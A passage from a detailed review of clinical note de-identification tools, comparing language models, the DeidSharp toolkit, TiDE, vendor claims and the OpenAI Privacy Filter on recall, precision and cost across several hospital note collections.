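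F1 can fall even when a change is worthwhile, and voting may be an example. Sonnet, DeepSeek and Kimi each processed the notes, and the program kept a deletion if at least two of them agreed. Recall rose from 0.981 to 0.986, precision fell from 0.844 to 0.832 and F1 fell to 0.902. That is about nine fewer misses and 31 more needless deletions, or between three and four for each additional identifier caught. A hospital that considers a miss ten times as bad as a needless deletion would want that trade, if it holds up on more than ten notes. At the prices the team recorded, calling all three models costs about 1.6 cents per note, compared with 0.9 cents for Sonnet alone.

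Voting among three runs of the same design did not help, because the runs tended to delete the same harmless text. Different models make more varied mistakes. The four best models shared only about a fifth of their misses, and those were mostly incomplete dates and local identifiers. Combining detectors that work in different ways, as Burkin does in the DeidSharp toolkit, may therefore help more than asking one model to check its own findings.

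Palacios and colleagues explain the result by arguing that everything the model needs is already in the note, so a second reading adds no information. This holds for a strong model that reads the whole note with good instructions, but not for every tool. In *NLP-based removal of personally identifiable information from Hungarian electronic health records*, a trained tagger left 147 of 12,472 identifiers in the text, and running it again on its own output reduced that number to 41. The developers attribute the gain to spelling and grammar mistakes in the notes. Most of the remaining identifiers were fragments, such as a first name without its surname.

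A second check also catches only the kinds of errors it is designed to find. In *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026), a small model reviews the home addresses and ID codes that an earlier step found in road accident reports and confirms or rejects each one. This can correct needless deletions, but it can't find identifiers that the earlier step missed. *Morpheus* (2026), a system for Greek clinical notes, searches the cleaned text for words that resemble people's names and for patterns such as telephone numbers, postcodes and email addresses, none of which would match a hospital's abbreviation.

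### Tuned prompts and a second set of notes

The team wrote the additions to the prompt after reading Sonnet's mistakes on the same 100 notes that they then used to measure the improvement. The fall from 61 misses to 13 therefore shows that Sonnet follows an instruction to remove "TCH", but not how well the prompt would work on new notes with abbreviations that nobody had listed. The ten re-marked notes are also a biased sample, because the team chose notes where the models disagreed with the annotators, and the newly marked terms came from the models' output. The fall from 0.972 to 0.847 is therefore likely to be larger than it would be in a random sample of the hospital's notes.

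*A Site Specific LLM Based PHI Redaction Tool* describes a separate system that had a recall of 95.7% to 97.1% on 3,000 notes for a registry of rare immune disorders. This is close to the Houston figures, and the sample is much larger, but the abstract includes no comparison of results with and without site-specific instructions.

The Houston team did have a second set of notes, 49 from pediatric neurology at the same hospital, in which a different group had marked 409 identifiers. They ran only the HIPAA prompt on it, so the local and balanced prompts remain untested on notes that weren't used to write them. The results on the second set also weaken the case against TiDE. It had found 76% of the identifiers in the oncology notes, but in the neurology notes it found 97.6% without its patient lists and 97.1% with them, the highest recall of any system. Opus had the best F1, 0.894 against TiDE's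 0.866, but its lead in F2 was only 0.001.

Palacios and colleagues conclude that the missing lists did not determine the outcome of the comparison, because TiDE's results were similar with and without them. But TiDE's recall on the neurology notes was already 97.6% without lists, which left little room for improvement. The test is therefore weak evidence about the oncology notes, where TiDE missed almost a quarter of the identifiers. TiDE may also have done well on the neurology notes because they contained mostly ordinary identifiers and their curators had prepared them for use with TiDE.

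TiDE's results at Stanford, where it was developed, vary just as widely. *TIDE 2.0* reports a recall of 0.39 for the old system on the SHIELD notes, using the same 80% matching rule as the other SHIELD scores. An earlier page, Stanford Medicine's *Agentic Tide 2.0 Alpha Release*, reports 0.57 to 0.87 depending on the category, but leaves out ages and hospitals. Because TiDE's recall ranges from 0.39 to 0.976, the language models' 20-point lead on the oncology notes is weak evidence of how they would compare on other notes. On the neurology notes, TiDE took 27 seconds, cost nothing per note and missed about ten of the 409 identifiers.

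## DeidSharp: combining a language model with older detectors

At Texas Children's Hospital, a model that reread its own output found few additional identifiers, while a vote among different models raised recall slightly. DeidSharp, an open-source toolkit that the independent researcher Burkin described in November 2026, combines detectors that differ even more. It runs a language model, hand-written patterns, and a trained tagger, and deletes everything that any of them flags. An earlier program, BoB, reached high recall on Veterans Health Administration documents by pairing rules with statistical models, according to *TIDE 2.0*. DeidSharp adds a language model small enough to run on one workstation with a 16 GB graphics card, so no patient's text leaves the hospital.

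### From the note to the redacted text

DeidSharp processes a note in this order:

1. Several detectors read the note at the same time. Patterns find dates, telephone numbers and record numbers. The tagger is a RoBERTa model trained on the i2b2 2014 corpus, and the language model is Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google. If the hospital supplies the patient's record, another detector searches the note for the names, dates and numbers in it.
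2. Each detector reports the position and category of what it found but not the text, so the program's logs never quote a patient's name.
3. If any detector fails, the program stops and returns nothing.
4. Otherwise, it replaces every span that at least one detector reported.
5. It searches the result for identifiers from the patient's record and withholds the note if any remain.

DeidSharp needs to stop when a detector fails, because otherwise a crash would look the same as finding no identifiers. A language model can also run out of output space partway through, as the smaller GPT-oss model did in Houston. DeidSharp then splits the text in two and runs the model again, and it stops if the output still doesn't fit. These checks don't help when a detector runs normally but misses a name.

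The test collections have no patient records attached, so Burkin could not test the record search or the final check. Recall might be higher in a hospital that supplies the records.

### Why the language model returns a list

In the Oxford tests, Gemma 7B returned whole notes and added an injury that never happened. DeidSharp, like LLM-Anonymizer, avoids this because its model never writes the note. The program sends the model about 2,000 characters at a time and restricts its answer to a list of items, each with a text and a type. It then searches the original note for each item. If the model lists a name that the note does not contain, the search finds nothing and the program drops the item.

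For the invented note about Ruth Huntington, a correct list has seven items, from "Ruth Huntington" to the telephone number. The program deletes the full name and leaves "Huntington disease" alone. If the model listed only the surname, the program would also delete "Huntington" from the disease name, because it removes an item wherever it occurs as a whole word. If the model listed "Mrs. Huntington", which is not in the note, the program would drop the item, and the name would stay unless another detector caught it.

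Short numbers cause similar trouble. *RedactOR* (Singh, Dzialo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Oracle whose model returns each identifier with a few neighbouring words, so the program can distinguish "76 years old" from "76 mg". Returning only the identifiers and these words also cut the model's output by about half. DeidSharp avoids most such cases by ignoring ages under 90 and identifiers of three digits or fewer, but if a patient is 93, it could still remove an oxygen reading of 93.

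### What each detector adds

Burkin divided the PhysioNet nursing notes by patient, tuned the program on one half and kept the other for the final test. The table gives the results on the tuning half, which contains 844 identifiers, for each detector alone and in combination. The last column is an estimate of needless deletions, F × (1 − P)/P, where F is the number of identifiers a tool finds and P is its precision, assuming each identifier takes one deletion.

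| Detectors | Recall | Precision | Missed | Needlessly deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% | 627 | 30 |
| Tagger | 87.0% | 58.3% | 110 | 530 |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% | 37 | 110 |
| Language model and the tagger's places | 97.9% | 74.7% | 18 | 280 |
| Language model and tagger | 98.7% | 57.1% | 11 | 630 |
| All three | 98.7% | 56.2% | 11 | 650 |

The language model missed 37 of the 844 identifiers, and the tagger missed 110. The tagger found 26 of the 37 that the model missed, leaving 11 that both missed. If the two systems' misses were unrelated, both would have missed only about five (37 × 110/844), so the systems have some weaknesses in common.

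Nineteen of those 26 were places, which fits the tagger's training on the i2b2 corpus, where hospitals have their own label. The tagger made about nine needless deletions for each of these places and about 50 for each of its other seven finds.

Patterns gave DeidSharp no measurable improvement, but Burkin kept them because they produce the same output every time. *TIDE 2.0* reports nearly the same result at Stanford, where adding patterns to a trained tagger changed overall recall by 0.3 points or less.

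Adding noisier detectors made the results worse. Adding lists of names and places from the US Census to the language model found two or three more identifiers but lowered precision from 71.7% to 51.7%. Adding a general-purpose tagger, with two extra recognisers for web addresses and licence numbers, to the clinical tagger raised recall from 87.7% to 89.7% but cut precision from 55.0% to 4.9%, which is more than 800 needless deletions for each identifier gained. Deleting everything that any detector flags works only if every detector is fairly precise or finds identifiers that the others miss.

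The choice of model affected precision more than recall. With no examples in the prompt, Ministral 3 14B had a recall of 96.6%, slightly above Gemma's 95.9%. But its precision was only 12.9%, compared with Gemma's 76.9%, so it made about 5,500 needless deletions while Gemma made 240. Adding forty fictional notes with correct answers to Gemma's prompt raised its precision to 83.8% and left its recall unchanged. Examples in the prompt had the same effect in the Oxford tests.

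### Asking the model to check the findings

To remove some of the needless deletions, Burkin showed Gemma each span it had listed, together with the note, and asked it to reject spans that were not identifiers but keep doubtful ones. This check undid about 66 needless deletions but also put about 208 real identifiers back into the notes. Precision rose from 84.2% to 87.5%, while recall fell by 24.6 points (95% interval 19.8 to 29.5), from 95.7% to 71.1%.

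Errors made up 16% of the spans that Gemma checked and about 24% of the spans it rejected, so the check was only a little better than rejecting spans at random.

The same model was far more useful as a check on the tagger. The table compares the two uses. Its counts are estimated from the published percentages, assuming that the model could reject only spans that no other detector had reported, as in the released version.

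| Findings checked | Real identifiers | Wrongly rejected | Errors | Correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 808 | 208 | 152 | 66 |
| The tagger's additions | 24 | 10 | 526 | 447 |

Gemma correctly rejected 85% of the tagger's errors but only 43% of its own, probably because whatever caused its errors the first time was still in the note. It also wrongly rejected a larger share of the tagger's real identifiers (about 40%) than of its own (26%). This lost only ten identifiers, because the tagger had added only about 24 that Gemma had not already found. Most of the ten were names of hospitals and wards. When Burkin barred the model from rejecting places and organisations, the check lost two identifiers and undid about 310 needless deletions.

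It is less clear why the model rejected so many identifiers it had correctly listed. Language models often verify answers better than they generate them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could state it unprompted. De-identification differs because the model copies text from the note instead of recalling it. *RankAlign* (2025) cites earlier work in which models disagreed with their own answers when asked to judge them, which is closer to what happened here.

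Models can also make the opposite error and accept their own wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. For each model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had written the answer itself. That fits Gemma's failure to reject most of its own errors.

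### Other systems that verify

Checks of this kind date from 2023, when *GPT-NER* followed each extraction with a yes-or-no question about whether it was right. *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction* (2023) had the model search for omissions, quote evidence for each item, and then remove unsupported items. These checks usually raise precision, but they can sharply reduce recall for one category. In *Generative AI for Named Entity Recognition in Low-Resource Language Nepali* (2025), a self-check on 100 examples raised precision on people's names from 0.78 to 0.93 with little change in recall, but lowered recall on dates from 0.71 to 0.23. Dates are the most common identifier in many clinical notes.

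Zhou, in *Design and Evaluation of a Post-NER Refinement Pipeline for Clinical Note De-identification*, started from the same RoBERTa tagger as DeidSharp. A local language model, Qwen3.5 27B, first checked the tagger's findings, rejecting some and extending others that covered only part of an identifier. It then searched the note for identifiers the tagger had missed. The table gives the share of identifying words found, whatever their category.

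| Notes | System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2 2014 | Tagger | 91.7% | 96.6% |
| | Tagger and check | 89.5% | 97.6% |
| | Tagger, check and search | 92.5% | 90.9% |
| MIMIC radiology reports | Tagger | 86.4% | 97.1% |
| | Tagger and check | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| | Tagger, check and search | 88.1% | 96.7% |
| Synthetic notes | Tagger | 87.8% | 85.4% |
| | Tagger and check | 76.6% | 96.2% |
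| | Tagger, check and search | 94.5% | 98.2% |

Burkin cites this work to support the view that verification helps when a model checks another detector. The figures support that only in part, because the check by itself lowered recall on all three collections. On the i2b2 notes, where the tagger was already precise, the check wrongly left in more than two identifying words for each needless deletion it undid. Zhou's model could reject anything the tagger had found, correct or not, whereas DeidSharp's can reject only what it did not list itself. The gains in recall came from the search and were largest on the synthetic notes, which contain kinds of identifier, such as email addresses, that the tagger had never seen in training.

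Singh and colleagues also use later passes to look for more identifiers. Their program masks everything found so far and sends the text back so that the model concentrates on the rest. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small 2024 model, most of the improvement came from the second pass, and there was little left to gain by the third. A stronger model may gain less, as Sonnet did in Houston, where Palacios and colleagues thought extra passes had led it to second-guess correct decisions.

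The verifier in *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* has two safeguards against this. The model must quote a passage from the crash report to justify keeping or dropping an item, and the program keeps every item marked uncertain. With the verifier and five pooled runs of the extracting model, the system found seven of 11 home addresses, up from five, and its false detections fell from two to none. The researchers introduced the pooling and the verifier together, so the verifier's own contribution is unknown, and 11 addresses are too few for a firm estimate.

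### Results on nursing notes and discharge summaries

For the final test, Burkin fixed several settings of DeidSharp in advance. The recall-first setting uses the patterns, the tagger and the language model. The balanced setting adds the model's check on the tagger's findings, and the precision-first setting leaves the tagger out. The comparison tools included deid, Philter and the Stanford/Penn tagger, a transformer that researchers had developed for radiology reports. (OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which the next section covers, found only about a third of the identifiers in either collection.)

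An identifier counted as found if a deletion touched any part of it. The 95% intervals come from resampling patients 1,000 times, rather than individual notes, because one patient's notes repeat the same names. The first table covers the 1,307 nursing notes that Burkin had kept for the final test, which contain 889 identifiers.

| System | Recall (95% interval) | Missed | Precision (95% interval) |
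|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp, recall-first | 98.9% (97.9–99.6) | 10 | 54.3% (49.5–59.6) |
| DeidSharp, balanced | 98.2% (96.9–99.2) | 16 | 70.5% (66.8–74.4) |
| DeidSharp, precision-first | 96.5% (94.9–97.9) | 31 | 83.2% (79.5–86.5) |
| deid, with local lists | 97.3% (95.7–98.6) | 24 | 72.6% (67.8–76.8) |
| deid, without local lists | 96.1% (94.2–97.6) | 35 | 72.4% (67.4–76.7) |
| Stanford/Penn tagger | 96.1% (94.6–97.3) | 35 | 63.6% (59.7–67.5) |
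| Philter | 91.5% (89.0–93.7) | 76 | 6.7% (5.8–7.6) |

No setting of DeidSharp clearly found more identifiers than deid with its local lists. The recall-first setting had 1.6 points more recall (interval 0.0 to 3.3) but much lower precision. The precision-first setting is the stronger result for the language model, because it found about as many identifiers as deid with 10.6 points more precision (6.8 to 14.9). deid had the advantage of being tested on notes from the hospital it was developed for. Even the run without local lists kept a list of hospital names, which adds 11 points of recall here, so it scored far above the 83.4% that deid's developers reported without any local knowledge. Nobody has yet tested such a hospital list together with a language model.

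The second table covers 494 discharge summaries with 29,023 identifiers. It adds the share of identifying characters that each system removed.

| System | Recall (95% interval) | Missed | Characters removed | Precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp, recall-first | 95.3% (95.0–95.6) | 1,371 | 97.1% | 95.9% (95.6–96.3) |
| DeidSharp, precision-first | 94.0% (93.6–94.4) | 1,742 | 96.0% | 99.3% (99.2–99.4) |
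| deid, with local lists | 92.1% (91.7–92.5) | 2,299 | 84.3% | 95.8% (95.4–96.1) |
| Stanford/Penn tagger | 73.8% (72.8–74.7) | 7,608 | 82.1% | 98.3% (98.1–98.6) |
| Philter | 99.4% (99.3–99.5) | 171 | 83.3% | 72.5% (71.8–73.1) |

Philter removed at least part of the most identifiers but left almost six times as much identifying text in the summaries as the recall-first setting did. It probably kept words on its safe list, such as "Hospital" in the name of a hospital. On average, the recall-first setting missed 2.8 of the 59 identifiers in a summary. Burkin did not report how many summaries had no identifying text left.

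### What 21 more identifiers cost

On the nursing notes, moving from the precision-first to the recall-first setting means adding the tagger. The number of identifiers found rises from 858 to 879, a gain of 21. The precision figures give the needless deletions:

precision-first: 858 × (1 − 0.832)/0.832 ≈ 174

recall-first: 879 × (1 − 0.543)/0.543 ≈ 740

The tagger therefore adds about 566 needless deletions, or 27 for each extra identifier it removes. Adding it is worthwhile if missing an identifier does more harm than about 27 needless deletions. About one in 28 of the additional deletions is a real identifier, so adding the tagger resembles lowering a deletion threshold to a probability of about 0.036.

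The calculation assumes one correct deletion for each identifier found. A tool that deletes a first name and surname separately makes two deletions, and one that deletes a whole address may cover several identifiers. Sampling error affects the ratio more. Varying only the precision of the recall-first setting across its interval gives a ratio between 20 and 35.

The balanced setting misses 16 identifiers and makes about 365 needless deletions. Compared with the precision-first setting, it finds 15 more identifiers, with about 13 extra needless deletions for each. The recall-first setting finds only six more than the balanced one, with about 62 extra needless deletions for each. If one miss is as bad as 27 to 62 needless deletions, the recall-first setting is better than the precision-first one, but the balanced setting is better than both. The figure of 62 is rough because it is based on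 six identifiers.

On the discharge summaries, the same switch from precision-first to recall-first found 371 more identifiers but made about 975 more needless deletions, or 2.6 for each additional identifier. The tagger caused far fewer needless deletions per identifier found there, so a hospital has to measure the ratio on its own notes.

### How far the evaluation goes

Stanford/Penn's low recall on the discharge summaries mostly results from how Burkin built the collection. To fill MIMIC's blanks, Burkin wrote rules that inferred from context what each one had contained. For example, a blank after "Dr." was taken to be a surname. Burkin read 100 of the blanks that no rule covered and found that every one stood for a name, so the program filled all such blanks with a first name or surname. These names make up 12,632 of the 29,023 identifiers (44%). Stanford/Penn found 40.7% of them and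 99.3% of the other identifiers, while DeidSharp's recall-first setting found 89.2% and 99.96%.

None of the 100 generated names sampled was misplaced, but up to 3% of all the generated names, about 380, could still be where something else belonged. DeidSharp's lead over deid also depends partly on the invented text, because deid's lists didn't include the made-up hospitals and towns. Without those places, the recall-first lead shrinks from 3.2 points to about 1.5, and the precision-first lead from 1.9 to about 0.2.

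Both collections come from one hospital and contain surrogate identifiers, so the tests don't cover real names or another hospital's note-writing habits. The comparison tools ran without any tuning, and Stanford/Penn ran without the rule-based component its developers pair it with. For DeidSharp, by contrast, Burkin had an AI assistant write the forty example notes after reading what the system missed in the tuning half. Nobody checked by hand whether some of the deletions counted as needless were actually identifiers, as many were in Houston.

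Burkin was the only author and used the same AI assistant to write the software and draft the paper, but took two steps that make the results easier to trust. The scoring program reproduced deid's published results exactly, and Burkin committed to four predictions before the final run, all of which held. The predictions are weak tests, however, because Burkin had already measured results on the final nursing notes five times during development, and only the project's own log shows when the predictions were made. The code and commands are public, so anyone with access to the notes can repeat the runs. Burkin did not test any other de-identifier built on a language model, so it is unclear how DeidSharp would compare with Sonnet and the Houston prompts on the same notes.

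## Vendor claims and the OpenAI Privacy Filter

A hospital that buys de-identification software often has only the seller's figures, unlike DeidSharp's users. John Snow Labs, a medical language software company, calls its accuracy "regulatory-grade", which suggests that the product meets a level set by a regulator. US law sets no such level, since neither Safe Harbor nor Expert Determination includes a minimum recall.

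### Forty-eight notes

*Can Zero-Shot Commercial API's Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text De-Identification?* (Kocaman, Santas and colleagues, 2025) compared Healthcare NLP, a John Snow Labs product, with cloud services from Microsoft (Azure) and Amazon and with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. All five authors work for John Snow Labs. The test set had 48 notes containing 1,479 identifiers. Deep-learning models marked the notes first, and the company's own experts then corrected the marks over several rounds. As with Stanford's SHIELD notes, this may favour products similar to those models.

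In the table, precision, recall and F1 count words, and the other columns count whole identifiers.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fully found | Partly found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare NLP | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1,342 | 124 | 13 |
| Azure | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1,258 | 164 | 57 |
| Amazon | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1,108 | 219 | 152 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 983 | 280 | 216 |

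The results depend partly on how the team matched labels. The answer key has six: names, dates, ages, places, ID numbers and contact details. The team translated each system's labels into these six and discarded findings that had no counterpart, such as professions and organisations. But the key counts clinics as places. If Azure's service found a clinic and labelled it an organisation, the team would have recorded a miss. Healthcare NLP could not lose points this way, because the team ran a version designed to output exactly these six labels. The paper does not report how many findings the team discarded. (In Oxford, Azure's service found 95.0% of the identifying words.)

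The prompt for GPT-4o contained one example and asked for the start and end positions of every identifier. Language models count characters badly, which is why LLM-Anonymizer and DeidSharp search the note for the text that the model returns. If the scoring relied on the positions GPT-4o gave, some of GPT-4o's misses may be counting errors.

Kocaman and colleagues conclude that only their product has regulatory-grade accuracy, "surpassing that of human experts", but they did not measure human performance on these notes. In other studies, human recall averaged 81% on deid's nursing notes and was 98.6% in Oxford. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) report 98.8% and 98.5% for two physicians in Antwerp, who were scored against a key they had helped make. Healthcare NLP's 97% is higher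 than the first of these figures and lower than the others, although the notes and scoring rules differ.

The claim that the product costs over 80% less than Azure's service or GPT-4o also assumes that the $7,000 monthly licence fee can be prorated. The team estimated a cost of $2,418 per million notes, compared with $13,125 for Azure, but included only about nine and a half days of the licence. A hospital that had to pay for the whole month would spend about $7,300, or 45% less than with Azure.

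### The company's 2026 table

*Clinical de-identification benchmarks 2026*, a page on John Snow Labs' website, cites a "95% regulatory-grade threshold". The number comes from the research literature, where Yogarajan and colleagues describe it as a rule of thumb. An F1 of 0.95 is also weak evidence that a tool prevents leaks, since a tool with perfect precision reaches it with a recall of only 90.5%. The company itself says a high F1 is not enough for HIPAA.

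The table gives the company's F1 scores for newer language models on the same 48 notes.

| System | All identifiers | Names | Dates | Contact details | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare NLP | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Claude matches the company's product on names, and GPT-5.5 beats it. The company attributes the language models' lower totals mainly to contact details and ages, but these make up only 96 of the 1,479 identifiers. Dates make up 582, so the models' lower scores on dates probably matter more. The answer key also marks 47 ages in the 48 notes, which suggests that it includes ordinary ages that Safe Harbor allows a hospital to keep. If so, a model that followed Safe Harbor would lose points for leaving those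 ages in. The page gives no recall figures for the language models, so a reader cannot tell whether they missed identifiers or deleted too much.

The company advises buyers to count partial matches as misses. By that rule, Healthcare NLP's recall in the 2025 test drops from 97% to 90.7%, and it left all or part of almost three identifiers in the average note. Some of this leftover text may be harmless, such as a title or a comma.

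The company's lead also depends on which notes are used. In the 2025 paper, Amazon's service trailed Healthcare NLP by 13 points of F1. In an earlier company study that the page cites, Amazon scored 0.96 and Healthcare NLP 0.97 on 100 notes from the i2b2 2014 corpus.

### What OpenAI built the Privacy Filter to do

The lowest F1 in the company's main table is 0.55, for the Privacy Filter, a free model that OpenAI released in April 2026. Several other groups have tested this model, and their results show how much a score depends on the test.

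To build the Privacy Filter, OpenAI trained a small language model, replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that assigns labels, and trained it again on labeled text. The filter runs on a laptop and labels a whole document in one pass. Its eight categories are people, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

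OpenAI (2026) recommends Privacy Filter for reducing the personal data in text before a company stores or logs the text or trains another model on it. OpenAI warns users not to treat the model as a guarantee of anonymisation or legal compliance. The August update of *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) repeats this warning. For medical text, OpenAI recommends testing on local documents, further training where local rules differ, and human review. It lists relying on the default settings without local testing as a potential misuse.

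Users can change the operating point through six settings that make the model quicker to start a deletion or slower to end one. The Google team adjusted its tagger in a similar way. Changing what counts as an identifier requires further training.

The Privacy Filter's categories do not match Safe Harbor's. OpenAI defines a private date as a date of birth or another date that identifies a private person, and trained the model to leave in details that are only loosely linked to someone. Safe Harbor covers every date directly related to the patient, including the day of a scan. The model also has no category for hospitals.

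### Recall from 29% to 98%

Two more studies tested the model without extra training. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran it on 32 collections of text, and Hellemans and colleagues ran it on 300 real notes from a Dutch-speaking hospital. The table lists their results with the others.

| Tester | Text | Unit of counting | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Synthetic general text | Word | 98.0% | 94.0% |
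| Uppala | Synthetic medical questions | Exact span | 81.8% | 32.4% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic medical and legal questions | Word | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| Hellemans and colleagues | Dutch hospital notes | Character | 72.1% | – |
| Burkin | Synthetic clinical search queries | Any overlap | 70.2% | 96.7% |
| John Snow Labs | Private collection of clinical notes | Word | 64% | 48% |
| Burkin | Nursing notes | Any overlap | 32.9% | 59.2% |
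| Burkin | Discharge summaries | Any overlap | 28.8% | 96.4% |

The 48% can be calculated from the company's published recall and F1. Burkin's 95% intervals are 26.2% to 38.8% for the nursing notes and 27.7% to 29.9% for the summaries, so chance does not explain the gap between these results and the others.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) measured the share of police reports that still contained a name after redaction. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from reports without names or explicit references to race, and the researchers had built a program, bc2, to remove them. GPT-5.5 searched the redacted reports for leaks, and the researchers corrected its counts using a sample of human judgements. The Privacy Filter left at least one name in 66.6% of 1,067 narratives, compared with 2.1% for bc2.

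A tool can fail on 66.6% of documents and still have fairly high recall per name. If a narrative mentions n names and the tool finds each with probability R, independently of the others, it misses at least one with probability 1 − Rⁿ. A failure rate of 66.6% then corresponds to a recall of about 90% with ten mentions and about 95% with 20. The race-blind charging result therefore does not show that the model is worse on police reports than on clinical notes. The figure for bc2 somewhat overstates performance, because the team had revised its prompts after finding errors in the same sample.

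### Why the results differ

A tool can score badly because its developers and the tester define identifiers differently. On the Dutch notes, the Privacy Filter found 97.4% of patients' names and 82.5% of dates, but only 12.6% of healthcare organisations and no professions. Hellemans and colleagues had added a search for the known names of patients and caregivers and a step that completed partial dates, so the model alone would probably have found less. John Snow Labs left out identifiers that did not fit OpenAI's categories, while Burkin counted everything on the Safe Harbor list. That difference alone would make John Snow Labs' figure higher than Burkin's.

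A tagger's score can also depend on whether its labels match those used in the scoring. *TIDE 2.0* gave six general-purpose taggers a score of zero for finding doctors' names in the SHIELD notes, because the taggers have one label for all people and the scoring required a separate one for doctors. When the paper pooled doctors and patients, the taggers found between 44% and 81% of the names.

People also disagree about which text is sensitive. In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) had 85 people redact passages from documents such as emails and medical forms. The participants removed 89.4% of the items that the researchers considered always sensitive, but only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depended on context.

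OpenAI's narrower categories cannot fully explain Burkin's result on the discharge summaries. The model found 8,359 of the 29,023 identifiers, of which 12,632 were names that Burkin had put into unlabelled blanks. It therefore missed at least a third of those names. Some of these names may have belonged to clinicians, whom the model might not treat as private people.

Numbers and dates in clinical notes often appear without explanation. OpenAI used short invented sentences to test whether explanatory phrases help Privacy Filter find them. The model found 92% of telephone numbers when a phrase such as "my home number" came before them, 57% when it came after, and 32% when there was none. For dates, the shares were 89%, 50% and 22%. The model found at most 41% of addresses in any condition, so the 25% that John Snow Labs measured in clinical notes is plausible.

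Burkin ran the model at its default operating point. On the discharge summaries, it missed 20,664 identifiers and made about 320 needless deletions, or about 65 misses for every needless deletion. A hospital that considers a miss worse than a needless deletion would want a much more sensitive setting. On the nursing notes, the model missed 597 identifiers and made about 200 needless deletions, so there is less room to trade precision for recall. Burkin did not test other settings, so how much they would improve recall is unknown.

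Training the model further might help more. OpenAI raised its F1 on the synthetic medical and legal questions from 0.55 to 0.96 by training it on a tenth of that collection's training data. But the collection marks only details about the person asking, so part of the gain probably came from learning that rule. The gain may be smaller on real hospital notes.

John Snow Labs sells a competing product, and Burkin, Hellemans and colleagues, and Walia and colleagues developed competing tools. Each group's own tool did much better than the Privacy Filter. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers know their test's labelling rules and usually tune their tools on similar text. Brynjólfsson and colleagues, who work for the technology company A10 Networks, argue that separate sets of labels let each model do best on its own benchmark. Commercial interest does not explain the whole spread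 in the Privacy Filter's results, because John Snow Labs reported about twice the recall for it that Burkin found with clinical notes.

The company's figures are also harder to check. It says it has published the ground truth for its Privacy Filter comparison, but in its detailed account of that test, it says the notes are private and cannot be shared.

### What to ask a seller for

A buyer should ask for recall in each category, with patients' names separate from clinicians'. The Privacy Filter's 72.1% on Dutch notes would mislead both a hospital that cared mainly about patients' names and one that wanted to hide the names of clinics.

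The test should use a random sample of the buyer's notes that the seller has not seen. Two people should independently mark the identifiers in the notes before seeing any tool's output, and then check what the tool flagged.

Each figure needs a confidence interval. Healthcare NLP's perfect recall on ages in the 2025 paper is based on only 47 ages, so it is compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 6%. A tool that finds all of 300 patients' names probably misses no more than 1%, if the names are independent. Repeated names are not independent, so the interval should come from resampling patients, as Burkin's intervals do.

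The seller should state the scoring rule and list every category of identifier left out of the count. Preferably, the rule counts an identifier as caught only if the software marks all of it, whatever label it assigns. The share of notes with no identifiers left is also useful. The test has to use the software version and sensitivity setting that the hospital will run.

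## The Alberta study of lost clinical information

Precision falls by the same amount whether a model needlessly deletes a clinic's fax number or the name of a drug. Palacios and colleagues put recall first because they think a needless deletion "only degrades data utility". To examine how much utility is lost, Aghakasiri and colleagues at the University of Alberta had physicians look at the deleted words.

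### Two collections, opposite results

The team used 2,000 MIMIC discharge summaries, with the blanks filled by Faker, and 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists. Some letters were typed, some scanned and some handwritten, so the team converted them with text-recognition software. A computer scientist and a physician then marked the identifiers by hand, treating clinicians' names, clinics' details and years of birth as ordinary text. The team replaced the identifiers with invented ones and garbled some of these to imitate the software's mistakes.

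Four of the tools they tested were:

- Llama 3.3 70B, with one worked example in its prompt
- a ClinicalBERT tagger trained on i2b2 notes
- Deidentify, which combines a neural tagger with patterns
- Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft

The table counts words.

| Notes | Tool | Missed | Needlessly deleted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Llama 3.3 | 66 | 2,404 | 99% | 75% |
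| Letters | ClinicalBERT | 474 | 27,397 | 93% | 20% |
| Letters | Deidentify | 1,591 | 17,450 | 78% | 25% |
| Letters | Presidio | 1,772 | 26,544 | 76% | 17% |
| MIMIC | Llama 3.3 | 8,861 | 50,158 | 94% | 73% |
| MIMIC | ClinicalBERT | 7,137 | 16,532 | 95% | 89% |
| MIMIC | Deidentify | 23,921 | 31,381 | 83% | 79% |
| MIMIC | Presidio | 28,252 | 216,510 | 80% | 34% |

Llama did better than ClinicalBERT on both kinds of error in the letters, but worse on both in the summaries. Each model did better on the text it had been prepared for. The Alberta team had refined Llama's prompt on a tenth of the letters, and ClinicalBERT's developers had pre-trained it on MIMIC notes.

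ClinicalBERT's lead on the summaries also depends on the scoring rule, which counted an identifying word as removed if the tool changed any part of it. When the team required the tool to remove the whole word, ClinicalBERT's misses on the summaries rose to 17,109 and its recall fell to 88%, while Llama's misses stayed at 8,861.

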